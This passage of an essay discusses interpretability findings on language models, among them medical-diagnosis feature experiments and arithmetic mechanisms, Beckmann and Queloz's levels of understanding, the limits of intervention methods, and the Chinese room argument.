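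In another case, the model was given a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and signs of liver trouble. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, became active although the word wasn't in the text, and the model suggested asking about disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, it suggested asking about her appetite, a question that would fit a gallbladder problem. The model had apparently inferred a fact about the patient and used it to choose the question.

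At the third level, a model stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact procedure that connects them. Beckmann and Queloz point out that a network's workings usually become simpler when it groks, which is hard to explain if it is only collecting more patterns. The network that learned clock sums fits this description well. But it was trained extensively on a single task, and Claude 3.5 Haiku used a less tidy method to add 36 and 59.

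### Many mechanisms at once

According to Beckmann and Queloz, a model that reaches the higher levels can still rely on the lower ones. It can repeat passages word for word, rely on which words often go together, and use crude rules of thumb, all while using more general methods for other things. They therefore think we should ask which mechanisms produce a particular answer, not where language models as a class belong on the scale.

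This may help explain why a model can define a rhyme scheme correctly and then fail to follow it. If different mechanisms produce the definition and the poem, a correct definition is little evidence that the model can follow the scheme. Nobody has traced that example, so the explanation is only a guess.

It also makes correct answers harder to trust. In one of Anthropic's medical cases, a man had chest-related symptoms and swollen ankles, and the model sensibly suggested asking about chest pain, which helps doctors tell two heart conditions apart. But the researchers couldn't tell from the diagram whether the model had compared the two conditions or had simply connected heart trouble with chest pain. A doctor who asked the question only because of that connection would be less reliable with the next patient.

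The mixture of mechanisms that Beckmann and Queloz consider a difference between models and people is probably a difference of degree. Someone who adds 36 and 59 in her head may remember that 6 and 9 make 15, estimate that the total is a bit under 100, and use both. If she can do this and still understand addition, relying partly on memory and estimates doesn't by itself show that a model lacks that understanding.

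### What looking inside leaves open

Information can be present in a system without the system using it. A researcher could learn from the leftovers in a restaurant's bins that the hamburgers are often burnt, but the cook may never have looked there. Similarly, a researcher might be able to tell from a network's activity whether the man in a story has paid, even if nothing in the network relies on that information.

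Changing something inside the network is a better test, but it can mislead too. In the experiment with opposites, the researchers had to use the replacement features at about four times their natural strength before the answer changed. Forcing a network into a state it never normally enters may show what it would do in that state rather than how it usually works. In another experiment, the researchers expected that activating the features for "unknown name" would make the model refuse to answer the question about Michael Jordan. It didn't, and they took this as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

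The diagrams are also incomplete because they show the workings of a replacement that approximates the model, and so miss some of what happens in the original. In the French version of the task with "small", one important step seemed to depend on which earlier words the model attended to, and the method couldn't detect this. Keller and Eisenmann conclude that such methods are still a long way from explaining everything that language models do.

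Beckmann and Queloz describe a young field with many results and little agreement on how to interpret them. Even a complete diagram wouldn't show how much of a model's arithmetic must depend on a general method before the model understands addition. Teachers have no such threshold for pupils either. They choose a pass mark because they have to decide who moves up a class, and someone deciding whether to rely on a model could reasonably do the same.

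The same checks would work on the Chinese room, where an inspector could ignore the operator and study his scratch paper. Suppose she finds one row of marks that appears whenever a message is about the hamburger, however the message describes it, and another that changes when somebody in the story pays. She alters the second row to match stories in which the customer paid. If the room then answers that the restaurant made money, that the man behaved honestly and that the waiter has no complaint, the marks represent what happened in the story and the rest of the system uses them. If only one answer changes, the scratch paper is more like Block's table. These checks wouldn't show whether the marks had ever been connected to real hamburgers, which would depend on where the marks came from, or whether the system experienced anything when it read about one.
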